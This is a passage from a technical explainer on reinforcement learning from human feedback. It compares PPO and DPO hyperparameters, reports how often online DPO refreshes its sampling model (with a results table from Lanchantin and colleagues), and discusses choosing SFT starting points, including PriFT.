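The two worst datasets came from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote on answers, and training on them greatly lowered safety scores. Even without these two, the best and worst datasets differed by 4.8 points. The choice of dataset therefore had a much greater effect than the choice between PPO and DPO.

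The larger batches cut training time from 60 hours to 12, because the software could generate more answers at once. However, the policy changed as it trained on each batch, so the later answers came from an outdated version of it. Sampling four answers per prompt, with batches half as large, recovered half of the lost performance and took 32 hours. These small differences in performance may be partly due to chance, since the baseline averaged 61.7 in this test but the same paper reports 62.2 for what it describes as the same setup.

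The best KL coefficient depended on the reward model. With the 13-billion-parameter model, results worsened sharply as the coefficient fell, so the researchers used 0.05. They could use a lower coefficient, 0.0325, with the 70-billion-parameter model. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a policy can be optimised further against a larger reward model before results worsen.

In DPO, β controls how far the policy must move to express a preference. For the policy to predict that people will choose the better answer 73% of the time, its scores for the two answers must differ by 1. This requires the log-probability of the better answer to rise relative to that of the worse one by 10 nats at β = 0.1 and by 100 nats at β = 0.01. A lower β therefore lets training push the policy much further before the loss levels off.

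*Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested DPO with β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and three learning rates, and found that a β of 0.01 with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ worked best. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimal policy when they use the same β, but the best β for DPO was a fifth of the best β for PPO with the smaller reward model. This is probably because neither method reaches its theoretical optimum in training, so the learning rate and number of steps also limit how far the model moves from its starting point.

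The best length of training depended on the benchmark. In a PPO run of three passes over the prompts, the score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers, kept improving. Performance on instructions with precise constraints was best after half a pass, and performance on school mathematics after one. Lowering the KL coefficient also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered the mathematics score. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so optimising against it more strongly improved the scores given by a GPT-4 judge. A developer who tuned on AlpacaEval 2 alone would train for too long to get the best results on the other two tasks.

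Advice about how many passes to make over the prompts doesn't always transfer between projects. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that more than one pass brought no improvement and sometimes made training collapse, and that repeated updates on one batch destabilised training. Huang and colleagues made more than eight passes and four updates on each batch, and their larger models still improved substantially.

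### How often to refresh the sampling model

During online training, one copy of the policy generates answers while another copy learns from them. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training steps between updates to the generating copy. They trained separate models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on real chatbot prompts, where a reward model scored the responses.

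In the table, the mathematics column gives accuracy on MATH500, and GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks:

| Training | Generating copy updated | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | Not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
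| DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Every DPO run for a task used the same checker or reward model to judge answers, and even the run with no updates used answers sampled from the starting model. The gap between never updating and updating frequently therefore comes mainly from how recent the answers were. This gap was much larger than the one between online DPO and GRPO, so a comparison of offline DPO with an online method such as PPO can reflect outdated samples more than the choice of algorithm.

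Updating every few steps was nearly as good as updating at every step, though the evidence for this is stronger in mathematics than in chat. With GPT-4o as the judge on Arena-Hard, updating every 10 steps scored 7.4 points lower than updating every step, but with an earlier version of GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was only 0.7 points. Less frequent updates also let servers generate the answers for several steps in parallel.

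The same number of update steps can change a policy by very different amounts. WebGPT's PPO made 128 small updates between rounds of sampling, more than the 100 that proved unstable for chat in the DPO experiments. But WebGPT's largest policy moved only about 12 nats over 18 rounds, an average of 0.67 nats per round, measured over a whole browsing session. How much the policy's answers change between rounds of sampling is probably a better guide to stability than the number of steps.

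Lanchantin and colleagues also found that online DPO often diverged suddenly. They made it more stable by increasing epsilon, a small constant in the optimiser that reduces updates when the gradient is close to zero. In mathematics training, answers were more likely to become extremely short when the reference policy stayed fixed, and updating it along with the copy that generated answers reduced the problem. In chat training, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the researchers adjusted for length when choosing which version to keep.

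Training only on chat prompts lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of prompt raised it to 57.3% and gave a higher AlpacaEval score than chat prompts alone (65.6 compared with 62.8). A developer who tuned only on chat benchmarks could have missed the drop in mathematics accuracy.

### Choosing where reinforcement learning starts

The SFT model with the highest score may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning, because that score usually reflects the quality of a typical answer, while reinforcement learning depends on the range of answers the policy gives.

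An SFT model with lower accuracy can be a better starting point for GRPO. Suppose one model always solves half of the training problems and never solves the rest, so its accuracy is 50%, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. If GRPO samples 16 answers per problem with a pass-or-fail reward, the first model's answers to any given problem are all right or all wrong, so it learns nothing. The second model gives at least one right answer to more than 99.9% of problems, nearly always alongside some wrong ones, so it can learn from nearly all of them.

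Repeated passes over the demonstrations can make a model more confident, so that reinforcement learning rarely has a chance to strengthen unlikely answers. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.5% appears in only about 8% of groups of 16 samples.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) changes how SFT treats tokens to which the original model gives low probability. Its simplest version multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token before SFT. For tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, ordinary SFT initially raises their scores in proportion to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The weighting changes these values to 0.16, 0.09 and 0.25, so the least likely token no longer gets the largest increase.

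Earlier methods took each token's weight from the model being trained, which can create a feedback loop. Tokens that start out likely get larger weights, become more likely and get larger weights still. Taking the weights from a frozen copy of the original model prevents this. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that change alone raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.76 percentage points.

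After reinforcement learning, models that had started with PriFT averaged up to 9.57 points higher than models that had started with other kinds of SFT. The PriFT models had also scored higher before reinforcement learning. How a developer carries out SFT can therefore have a large effect on the final result. Wang and colleagues tested the models on mathematics, code and medical questions, not open-ended dialogue.

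InstructGPT's SFT baseline was trained for 16 passes over the data, but PPO started from a separate model trained for only two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Of the variations tested, only the 10% mixture made a noticeable difference, and one pass worked about as well as two. The most direct way to choose a starting point is to run reinforcement learning briefly from several candidates and compare the results. Best-of-n scores take less compute and are also a useful guide, because they show whether a policy can produce better answers than its typical one.
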